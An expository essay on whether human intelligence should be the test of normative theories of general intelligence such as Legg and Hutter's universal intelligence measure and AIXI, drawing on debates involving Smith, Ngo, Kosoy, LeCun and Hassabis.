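# Human intelligence as the test of a theory of general intelligence

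## What a normative theory of intelligence says, and what it would mean for humans to satisfy it

A normative theory of intelligence describes what an ideally intelligent agent would do, whether or not such an agent exists. Humans are the usual example of general intelligence, which raises the question of whether they behave as such an agent would and, if not, whether the fault lies with the theory or with them.

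The most fully worked-out theory of this kind is called universal artificial intelligence. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) traces it to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff found an ideal method for predicting sequences of binary digits. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to define an ideal agent called AIXI. Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg then turned the theory into a score that any agent, human or machine, could in principle receive. Whether people satisfy the theory depends a good deal on what "satisfy" means.

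### Norms and descriptions

The product of 17 and 24 is 408. Suppose a third of a class of schoolchildren write 308 because they forget to carry when they add 68 to 340. Their mistake is no reason to revise the rules of multiplication, but a psychologist who had predicted that children of this age carry reliably would have to revise that theory. The rules of multiplication are normative because they determine which answer is right, whatever the children write. The psychologist's theory is descriptive, so the children's actual answers can refute it. A good descriptive theory of this class should predict that some children will write 308, and would therefore be a bad guide to multiplication.

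A normative theory of intelligence sets a standard for behaviour, roughly as the rules of multiplication set a standard for children's sums. Critics can still object that the theory contradicts itself, or that it recommends conduct nobody would call intelligent on reflection. But the fact that people do not behave as it recommends is not an objection of either kind without further argument.

Hutter (2012) makes the same distinction in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but claims that ideal rational behaviour has a complete formal definition. He classifies research on intelligence by whether it concerns thinking or acting, and whether its standard is humans or rationality. Cognitive science studies how humans think. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, concerns how humans act.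 Universal artificial intelligence concerns rational action, so it makes no claim about human beings or about what goes on inside an agent.

The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect in one respect, because "intelligence" named a human trait long before anyone wrote an equation for it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts with ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them from psychologists, and distills them into a single informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Ideas about human intelligence therefore helped shape the norm, even though it doesn't refer to any human's performance.

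### Agents, environments and simplicity

In the formal version of that definition, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on everything that has happened to it so far. Legg and Hutter allow it to be a computer program or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The environment is whatever responds to the actions. In each cycle it sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. This can represent almost any goal, because the environment determines what earns reward. In a chess environment, for example, the agent earns reward by winning.

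Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing "two" earns 25. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and switch.

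A measure of general intelligence has to cover many environments, because success at one game is not enough. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones, provided that the total reward it gives cannot exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, so equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already use this principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the four numbers, but people reject 58 because its formula is needlessly complicated.

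The theory measures how simple a thing is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. This machine has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer if given a suitable translating program. Switching to a different reference machine therefore adds at most the length of the translator to any complexity, though it can still change which of two agents ranks higher.

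### The measure

With these parts in hand, Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here Υ (capital upsilon) is the score of the agent π. E is the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward, and μ is one of those environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, a number from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ on the reference machine. The environment's weight in the score is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1024.

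A toy example with three environments, whose descriptions take 1, 2 and 3 bits, shows how the sum behaves. It compares a specialist, which is excellent in the simplest environment but nearly useless in the other two, with a generalist, which is middling in all three.

| Environment | Description length | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
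| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.875 | 0.4875 | 0.525 |

The specialist scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875, and the generalist scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525. The generalist wins only narrowly because the specialist excels in the environment with the greatest weight. If the specialist had excelled in environment C instead, its score would have been 0.1875. If it had earned 0.975 in A instead of 0.9, the two agents would have tied. So the measure favours breadth but doesn't guarantee that the broader agent scores higher, because the score depends on how much reward an agent collects and how simple the environments are in which it collects it.

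Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play chess. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so playing it well adds little to the sum, and Deep Blue misses even simple patterns in other environments. They rank it below an agent that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random.

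### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that results from asking what would maximise such a score. It begins with every program that might be generating its environment. It strikes out the programs that disagree with what it has seen so far and gives each survivor a weight according to its length, so that short programs count for more. Then it considers every possible way of behaving for the rest of its life, works out how much reward each would bring if each surviving program were the true one, takes the weighted average, and performs the first action of the best plan. After the next observation it goes through all of this again. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

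AIXI finds the policy p that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q) and takes that policy's first action. The sum is over every program q that fits the history so far, where ℓ(q) is the length of q and V(p, q) is the value of following p if q is the environment.

A policy is a complete rule for acting, ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and V(p, q) is the reward that policy p would collect from now until the end of the agent's life if q were the environment.

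Suppose AIXI has one move remaining, left or right, and only two programs fit its history. A 3-bit program outputs a reward of 0.4 for going left and 0 for going right. A 5-bit program outputs 0 for going left and 1 for going right. Going left is then worth 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05, and going right is worth 1 × 1/32, or about 0.031. AIXI goes left, giving up the chance of the larger reward because the simpler program has four times the weight.

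No agent has a higher universal intelligence than AIXI, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) quotes this condition from earlier work. The claim concerns only the weighted average across environments. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a recent statement of the theory, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, stress that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

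No agent can do well in every environment, as an example from Hutter shows. In one world, an agent whose first action is 0 goes to "heaven", where it receives the full reward ever after, and an agent whose first action is 1 goes to "hell", where it receives nothing. In another world the two actions have the opposite effects. The agent must choose before it has any evidence about which world it is in, so it cannot do well in both. If the worlds have descriptions of 1 and 2 bits, their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. An agent that reasons like AIXI chooses the action that leads to heaven in the simpler world. If heaven is worth 1 in total, the agent scores 0.5 out of a total weight of 0.75, and in the other world it does worse than an unintelligent agent that made the opposite choice. A bad result in one environment therefore does not prove that an agent has violated the norm.

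Neither the measure nor AIXI is computable, because both definitions rest on the length of the shortest program for a string, and no program can work out that length for every string. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked whether AIXI is at least "limit computable", which means that some program could give provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody could tell when they had settled. Standard AIXI is not limit computable when it has an endless future to plan for. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and detecting a tie is hard even though choosing between tied actions is easy. Another is that the standard formula for the value of an endless future assumes that the agent's interaction with its environment never ends. Leike and Hutter correct the formula and settle for an agent within a small margin of the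 best, which is limit computable. That agent is still far from usable, and the practical programs modelled on AIXI make much heavier compromises.

### Three things "satisfy" can mean

A person might satisfy this theory by reaching its optimum, by scoring well on its measure, or by running a procedure in the brain that approximates AIXI's. People who ask whether humans fit the theory seldom say which they mean, and a person could easily satisfy it in one sense but not another.

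An agent reaches the optimum if it collects as much weighted reward as AIXI would. No human could do this across all computable environments, since every avoidable lapse of memory or attention in any of them loses some reward. But a human may easily do it in a particular environment. For example, someone who always guesses "one" in the coin game with fair coins plays perfectly, even if they know nothing about probability and just like the number.

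AIXI's uncomputability does not by itself show that a human brain, which is presumably computable, could not match it over a fixed, finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter observe that only finitely many policies differ over a given number of cycles, so the best of them fits into a finite table, which a computer can follow. But no program can find the right table for every lifetime, and the table would be too large for a human brain to hold. In the coin game, an agent can receive six different signals in a round (none, one or two heads, with or without a payment), so a table covering every possible history over twenty rounds needs about 730 trillion entries.

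An agent using the table could also reach the optimum without running anything like AIXI's procedure, because it would look up each action instead of weighing hypotheses and making plans. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this sort to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent succeeds. If it succeeds across a huge range of environments, it scores high, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Anyone who finds that reply unsatisfying wants a theory of thinking, and Legg and Hutter's theory is not meant to be one.

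Scoring well is a looser standard, and probably the one most people have in mind when they call humans generally intelligent. It sets no minimum score, so whether an agent meets it depends on how other agents score. The generalist in the toy example earns 60 per cent of the total weight, which is more than the specialist earns but well short of perfect. Nobody knows how humans would score on the full measure. Legg and Hutter expected a person to spot and exploit the structure of extremely simple environments, but would not guess about complex ones. They pointed out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and raised the possibility that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

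Genewein and colleagues mention the option of restricting the range of tasks to those of present and future human interest, but warn that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees proved for AIXI. Narrowing the range would very likely also raise humans' standing, but it would not change their standing on the original measure.

The claim that people run an approximation of AIXI describes how they think, so evidence about people can refute it, unlike the norm itself. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, 2025), a paper on building a programming language out of operations on long vectors, proposes that if humans were close to optimally rational, their mental representations should approximate AIXI's. This inference needs support, because the look-up table behaves optimally and represents next to nothing. Brains are far too small to hold the table and must compress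 their experience somehow, which makes some kind of internal model likely but does not show that the model resembles a weighted list of programs.

Resembling AIXI's procedure does not ensure a good score either. Legg and Hutter describe an environment modelled on a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives nothing, and sliding down in the cycle after a climb gives 2^(−k). An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding from the first cycle receives a total of 1/3. An agent that weighs every program just as AIXI does, but considers only the next reward, stays at the bottom even after learning exactly how the slide works, because resting always gives more than climbing in the next cycle. Resting from the start gives a total of 1/16, less than a fifth of the available reward. A person who reasoned impeccably about evidence but never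 planned beyond the next moment would have the same problem.

The three meanings also call for different evidence. If satisfying the theory means reaching the optimum, a single avoidable error would show that humans do not satisfy it. If it means scoring well, errors would matter only by lowering the total score, which researchers would have to estimate by testing people in a large sample of environments. If it means running an approximation of AIXI, even a perfect score would not settle the question, and the evidence would have to come from studying how people think.

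## The argument that a theory of intelligence must fit humans first

Because humans are the usual example of general intelligence, it seems natural to demand that a theory of general intelligence fit them before anyone relies on it for machines. That demand makes human cognition the benchmark for the theory. The argument for this human benchmark runs as follows:

1. A theory of anything must fit the agreed cases of that thing.
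2. Humans are the agreed case of general intelligence.
3. So a theory of general intelligence must fit humans.
4. Humans do not behave as universal artificial intelligence recommends.
5. So universal artificial intelligence is a theory of something else.

It is reasonable to ask that a theory of intelligence fit agreed cases, because without them a theorist could call anything intelligence and nobody could object. Legg and Hutter rely on such a case when they remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. This example counts against that measure only because everyone already agrees that bacteria are not very intelligent.

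Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, defends a slightly broader version of the premise about humans. He says the only general intelligence that exists is that of animals, especially humans, and wants researchers to model their idea of artificial general intelligence on it. He infers that any generally intelligent agent needs drives such as curiosity and self-preservation, since an agent without them could not succeed in a hazardous and changing world. Animals do have these drives, but they also share an evolutionary history, so their common features are a poor guide to what intelligence requires. Every human brain needs oxygen, for example, but nobody would include oxygen in a definition of intelligence. Minai's own definition is compatible with this objection, because it allows different agents in different environments to be generally intelligent in infinitely many ways.

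The argument's weak spot is the word "fit", which must mean the same thing in lines 3 and 4 for the conclusion to follow. A theory of good chess would be wrong if it rated the world champion a beginner, but it could easily be right if it called three of the champion's moves in a particular game mistakes. The champion might agree after looking at the game again. Likewise, everyone agrees that humans are intelligent, and perhaps that they are more intelligent than mice, but not that everything they do is intelligent. This agreement supports line 3 if "fit" means that the theory must count humans as intelligent and rank them sensibly against other agents. Line 4 uses "fit" in a much stronger sense, in which a theory fails to fit humans if they do not always act as it recommends.

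### Two readings of a mismatch

In a simple guessing game, a light comes on at the left in 70 per cent of rounds and at the right in the rest, in random order, and the player guesses the side. Someone who guesses left at random 70 per cent of the time will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of rounds, while someone who always guesses left will be right in 70 per cent. After enough rounds, AIXI would very likely always guess left. If most people kept mixing their guesses, one reader of the results could conclude that AIXI is a bad model of intelligence, and another that people play this game badly. Both conclusions are consistent with the results, so choosing between them requires some other basis.

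One way to decide is to show the players the arithmetic. If they accept it and start guessing left every time, their considered judgement agrees with the theory, and it is hard to use their earlier guesses against it. If they understand the arithmetic and still refuse, their reasons matter. A player might suspect that the order isn't random and be looking for a pattern, or might find it dull to press the same button all afternoon. Such a player is working on a different problem from the one the theory was applied to, so the mismatch neither refutes the theory nor shows that the player falls short. But if the players have the goal and beliefs that the theory assumes and can still defend their choice, that choice counts against the theory.

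The direction of the mismatch also matters, because poor performance doesn't contradict a theory about the best possible performance. Genewein and colleagues compare universal artificial intelligence with thermodynamics, which isn't enough by itself to build a modern engine. Thermodynamics does limit what engines can do. An engine that takes in heat at 450 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/450, or a third, of the heat into work. If a real engine manages 15 per cent, nobody concludes that the theory is about something other than engines. If one managed 40 per cent, physicists would have to revise the theory.

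The comparison is imperfect because physicists can measure heat and work without settling what makes a good engine, whereas people disagree about what to measure in the case of intelligence. AIXI's optimality on the weighted average is mathematically proven, so no human could refute it by scoring higher. But that average could be the wrong measure of intelligence. If it ranked people below agents that everybody regards as stupid, that would be a serious objection, and replying that the people must be stupid too would not answer it. Someone who blames the humans for every mismatch with the theory needs independent grounds for accepting the theory.

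### A definition distilled from experts

Legg and Hutter accept a version of the demand, writing that a definition must "encompass the essence of human intelligence, as well as other possibilities". They look for this essence in experts' accounts of human intelligence. Alfred Binet, who made the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed judgement and "adapting oneself to circumstances". Another psychologist, W. V. Bingham, wrote about solving new problems, and David Wechsler wrote about acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment.

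Legg and Hutter find three common ideas in the ten definitions they used to form their own. Intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment. It involves success, which implies a goal. The definitions also strongly emphasize learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual cannot fully know the environment in advance.

Legg and Hutter then compare their definition with others that look different. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and add that other abilities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. They object to Lewis Terman's definition, the "ability to carry on abstract thinking", because in their view it only moves the problem to defining abstract thought.

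This is a fit with the concept of intelligence, the sort of fit that the agreed case can support. It does not depend on showing that Binet's pupils behaved like AIXI. But Legg and Hutter say they chose the ten definitions for their similar perspective, so the fit is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The definitions also require less breadth than the formal measure does. Robert Sternberg's concerns success "within your sociocultural context", and Anne Anastasi's, from the later group, concerns survival and advancement within a particular culture. Legg and Hutter answer that culture is part of a person's environment. That is true, but a person can do well in their own culture and still be hopeless in most computable environments. Minai keeps the narrower idea and defines general intelligence by how an agent copes with almost all situations in its native environment, including very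 novel ones. The experts' definitions give good reason to want breadth, but extending it to every computable environment needs a separate argument.

### Smith's optimal learner

In *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)*, the mathematician Warren Smith (2006) tried to meet the stronger version of the demand. He described a learner that is optimal in the long run and argued that human intelligence works in essentially the same way.

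His definition is based on tests, each consisting of a program that generates problems using random bits and a program that scores the answers. The learner does not know how the problem generator works. It may try as many answers to a problem as it likes before asking for the next one, and it keeps the score of its final answer. Both programs must run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of their input. The answers must therefore be quick to check, though they may be slow to find. For example, finding a factor of 9797 takes some searching, but checking that 97 is a factor takes one division. One learner is more intelligent than another if in the long run it scores at least as well on every test and better on some.

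No learner can get full marks on every test. A test could ask for N bits in round N and award a point only if they match N new coin tosses. Any learner's expected total is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while the highest possible total grows without limit. Smith therefore asks only that his learner do as well in the long run as any particular rival that runs in polynomial time. He calls such a learner a "uniformly asymptotically competitive intelligence", or UACI.

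The UACI goes through a list of all polynomial-time programs, adding one to its collection each round. It runs the collected programs on past problems, with new random bits, to estimate how well each would have scored. It answers the current problem with the program that has the best record so far. Because the list includes every polynomial-time rival, the UACI eventually finds any given rival or a program at least as good. If it splits its time equally between answering and searching, it needs only about twice the rival's computing time in the long run. The UACI compares programs by their results, whereas AIXI weighs hypotheses about its environment, but Smith regards his work as a rediscovery of Hutter's ideas.

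The long run can be very long, because the time it takes to find a rival doubles with each extra bit in the rival's program. Smith argues from widely believed conjectures about computation that no method can avoid this in the worst case. His upper limit for the human brain is 4 × 10¹⁷ bit operations a second, or about 10²⁷ in eighty years, which is less than 2⁹⁰. Even if testing a program took a single operation, a brain could not test every 90-bit program in a lifetime, and 90 bits is about what it takes to store the word "mathematics" as text. People therefore can't be running this search from scratch. They must start with a great deal built in, search far more cleverly, or do something else entirely. Smith knows that the construction is impractical and discusses ways to improve it. He also admits that his hypothesis about humans is deliberately vague.

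Smith offers four kinds of psychological evidence for it. One is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904. Smith takes this as a sign of a single general learner. But good health or fast nerves would also help on every test, and a correlation between people's scores is weak evidence about how any one person's mind works. Smith himself thinks the evidence for Spearman's principles is weaker than psychologists usually claim.

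Smith next cites Jean Piaget's finding that children replace less adequate ideas with more adequate ones in much the same order in every culture. He says this is compatible with a UACI that searches by refining programs that already work. The UACI in his proof does not search like that, so the fit depends on an added assumption.

Smith's account of forgetting also depends on the added assumption. A learner trained on one kind of problem and then switched to another would lose some of its skill at the first, then relearn it faster than it originally learned it, much as people do. But the UACI in the proof keeps testing its programs on their entire history, so it has to store every problem it has met. Human forgetting is evidence against that version, and Smith can count it in his favour only by changing the design.

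The last kind of evidence is how long people take to learn and perform a task. People take a long time to discover how to walk, multiply or solve a Rubik's cube, but can then do it quickly. Their improvement with practice often follows a power law, in which each doubling of practice cuts the time needed by about the same proportion. Smith reports a proof that, given some standard assumptions, UACIs show power-law learning on a certain class of problems. This is the most specific of his four points because it predicts the shape of the learning curve, but it is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because other kinds of learner produce the same shape.

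Smith grants that none of the individual findings is very convincing, but compares them to square inches of an elephant's skin, fifty of which would make a good case for an elephant. The strength of such a case depends on how likely the findings are on rival hypotheses. If each of fifty independent findings is 1.1 times as likely on his hypothesis as on a rival, together they favour his by about 117 to 1. If each is equally likely on both, no number of them favours either. Smith mostly shows that the findings are compatible with his hypothesis, and seldom that a rival would have made them less likely. He recognises this problem in the case of sleep, which his hypothesis neither predicts nor rules out. A rival that explained everything his hypothesis explains, and sleep too, would be better.

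If the hypothesis about humans is false, the theorem about the UACI is still true, but Smith loses a reason for thinking that his definition captures what people mean by intelligence. He also appeals to humans earlier. Newborn humans are less competent than most newborn animals, and an adult starts out worse than a bird at remembering where seeds are hidden, but people can become better with effort and time. Smith concludes that final competence is what matters. Legg and Hutter also consider children, who know little but learn quickly, and conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as fast as the problem allows. They point out that an agent might eventually solve a problem just by trying a vast number of solutions, which need not take much intelligence. This is a fair description of the UACI. Both definitions start from humans but differ on whether speed matters, so agreeing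 on the example is not enough to settle the definition.

### One theory for all minds, or one scale

Pei Wang, in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, wants a single theory that describes natural intelligence and also prescribes how to build artificial intelligence. He complains that psychologists usually take "intelligence" to mean human intelligence and computer scientists take it to mean solving problems, so neither group separates what is essential to intelligence from what is peculiar to humans or to ordinary programs. He defines intelligence in terms of adaptation with limited knowledge and resources. The definition has to classify natural systems as intelligent or unintelligent roughly as everyday usage does. It must also cover more than human intelligence but exclude conventional computers.

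This demand concerns which cases a theory counts as intelligent, so a theory can meet it even if much human conduct falls short of the theory's standards. The demand is harder than it first appears for Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives every agent a score but draws no line between intelligent and unintelligent ones. The theory's double role as description and prescription does create a difficulty for Wang, though. If people sometimes fall short of a principle, a full description of their behaviour has to include lapses that a good prescription must leave out. One theory can do both only if it describes general principles that people follow imperfectly. Wang does not ask for a closer match. He warns that researchers who take inspiration from biology often come to treat the human way as the only way, and then build what he calls "artificial human intelligence".

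Genewein and colleagues start from AIXI rather than from humans. In their account, AIXI's way of updating its beliefs on evidence and its preference for simple hypotheses follow from first principles. On this view, AIXI is the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence, and humans occupy one region of it. They use "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, and in the extreme case could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task.

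Human performance is used here only to label points on the scale, not to define what the scale measures, much as the freezing and boiling points of water mark a thermometer without defining temperature. If this picture is right, AIXI doesn't have to fit humans, because it is the top of the scale and humans are only one of the things measured on it.

The first principles may show how an agent should weigh evidence and plan if it wants to maximise its average reward over all computable environments, but they do not show that this average is what people mean by intelligence. Suppose someone renamed universal intelligence "simplicity-weighted reward". Every theorem about AIXI would still hold, but nobody could use the human benchmark to refute the theory, because nobody has prior opinions about simplicity-weighted reward. The human case is relevant only to the claim that this quantity deserves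 the name "intelligence", and supporters of that claim still rely on something like Legg and Hutter's survey of definitions. Genewein and colleagues themselves mention the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

### Momentum, fitness and the space of minds

More modestly, the human case may be evidence about whether a simple theory of intelligence exists, even if such a theory doesn't have to match human behaviour. The AI researcher Richard Ngo used it this way in September 2018, when, as the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* records, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality". He meant a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness".

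Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum. Momentum has a short formula, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can calculate an organism's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and everything around it. Human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copy anyone has built. Ngo granted that people can reason about many things they did not evolve to deal with, which suggests something more orderly underneath. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment without its fitness having a simple formula. He doubted that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, and he did not count AIXI as one, for the same reason that he did not count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology.

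Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that a messy brain does not rule out a simple theory, because the theory is about "mindspace as a whole rather than describing a particular rather arbitrary point inside it". A fairly simple theory of planets can describe which continent shapes are possible and which are likely, even though no simple equation gives the coastline of Africa. Brains are complicated because of their hardware, the particular surroundings and goals they adapted to, and arbitrary flaws in their design, none of which a theory of minds in general has to include.

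She also said that fitness can be treated mathematically. Another participant in the discussion cited the Price equation. For example, half the beetles in a population are green and leave three offspring each, half are brown and leave one, and the young inherit their parents' color. According to the equation, the share of green beetles changes by the covariance of greenness and number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. That is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25, so the green share rises from a half to three quarters. The equation holds for any population of this kind, but a biologist has to study beetles to learn why the green ones leave more young. So Ngo was right that fitness has no simple formula in terms of traits, but there is still a simple theory about it, as Kosoy argued.

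Kosoy also argued, more boldly, that rationality is in one sense more fundamental than physics, because it tells people how to find the correct theory of physics. Kosoy concluded that Occam's razor should lead us to expect a simple theory of rationality. Ngo answered that mathematics allows people to analyse noughts and crosses, but is much more complicated than the game. His example shows that a tool for understanding simple things need not be simple, so rationality's fundamental role in acquiring knowledge is a poor reason to expect a simple theory of it. Kosoy's argument about the space of minds is stronger without this one.

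A commenter who had once shared her view raised a different objection. Multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers, is a simple and purely mathematical task. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and he applied it repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices to lower the exponent to about 2.81. For n = 1,024, this means about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Later methods have still lower exponents but are far more complicated. So algorithms do not get simpler as they get better, and an excellent algorithm for intelligence might be messy even without any accidents of evolution.

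Kosoy thought that matrix multiplication probably either has a best exponent, which mathematicians can reach with an algorithm they understand and can prove optimal, or requires endlessly more complicated algorithms as the exponent approaches its limit. Mathematicians may be able to prove the second case too, and either way they would understand how hard the problem is. She expected a theory of intelligence to similarly define intelligence and predict how much of it a program can have, given its length and computing time. Another reply was that it may be intractable to prove anything about some complicated things. A program produced by machine learning can work well and still be very long and hard to reason about. Kosoy attributed the current lack of theory to the field's youth, which is possible, but her two alternatives leave out the case where the truth has no proof that humans could find.

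The matrix example counts more against hopes of a simple algorithm than against a normative theory. Every method of multiplying matrices, however intricate, must produce the same table, which can be defined in one line. Since the best methods for meeting a simple standard can be complicated, the messiness of human brains is weak evidence against a simple standard for intelligence. It is stronger evidence that knowing the standard will not explain much about how a brain, or any other capable system, does well by it.

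Ngo later questioned the ideal of perfect intelligence, suggesting that intelligence may be a concept that makes sense in ordinary cases but not at the extreme. Similarly, one organism can be fitter than another, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be. AIXI is at least one precise definition of a perfect agent, once someone has chosen the reference machine and how far ahead the agent should look. It is harder to establish whether AIXI is the extreme of what people mean when they call one person cleverer than another. Some years later, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised. He also wrote that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

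## Whether humans are general enough to be the test case

The argument for a human benchmark assumes that humans are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they are not. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that human intelligence consists of whatever abilities evolved because they helped the species survive. He thinks talk of artificial general intelligence rests on a "hidden assumption" that human intelligence is general. If it were, he says, a $30 gadget couldn't beat people at chess.

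### Chess, walking and blind spots

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that calling humans general is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it. They apply this objection whether people mean that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, handling small objects and thinking abstractly, or that humanity can specialise in whatever it likes, from plumbing to advanced mathematics.

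They dispute the claim about the average adult by pointing out that few adults can play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do easily, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess, which people find hard, proved much easier for computers. They argue that people walk easily because human survival depended on it, not because walking is simple. If so, people are poor judges of which tasks are simple, and may be equally poor judges of how much they can do.

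Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, to dispute the claim that human intelligence is general. Carlsen shows how well a person can adapt to chess, yet it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun attributes this to the limits of human memory, since looking ahead in chess means keeping track of a huge tree of possible moves.

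This shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but generality is a matter of breadth. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist and less about skin than a dermatologist, but is still the more general doctor. Similarly, Deep Blue could find winning chess moves but couldn't play checkers or go out and buy milk, as the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*. People have built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale, although their distant ancestors rarely faced a harder engineering problem than making a spear.

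Goldfeder and colleagues agree that humans are remarkably good at learning, but say this holds only within the range of tasks humans evolved to address. People can learn calculus, although humans did not evolve to do it. If calculus falls outside the range, the claim is false, but if it falls inside because people can learn it, no human achievement could ever count against the claim.

They also suggest that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. This is hard to assess, because nobody can cite a limit that nobody perceives. The limits they name are ones that people have noticed and sometimes worked around. Humans cannot navigate by echoes as bats do, for instance, but they have built sonar. Any argument that humans have a vast number of unnoticed failures has to rest on counting the problems that could exist.

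### What a brain could learn in principle

The disagreement became public in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence made no sense. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Hassabis also used the chess example to support human generality, saying it is amazing that people invented chess at all, and that Carlsen plays it so well with a brain that evolved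 for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt it is obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right that an ability in principle may be of little use in practice. A patient clerk with enough paper could follow any chess program by hand, but if the program needs a billion steps to choose a move and the clerk completes one a second, the opening move will take about 32 years. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that a universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machines it imitates, and that speed may be part of what makes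 behaviour intelligent. Following a program is also easier than finding one. Hassabis's claim is about learning, and as Smith's optimal learner shows, a search that is guaranteed to succeed can take far longer than a lifetime.

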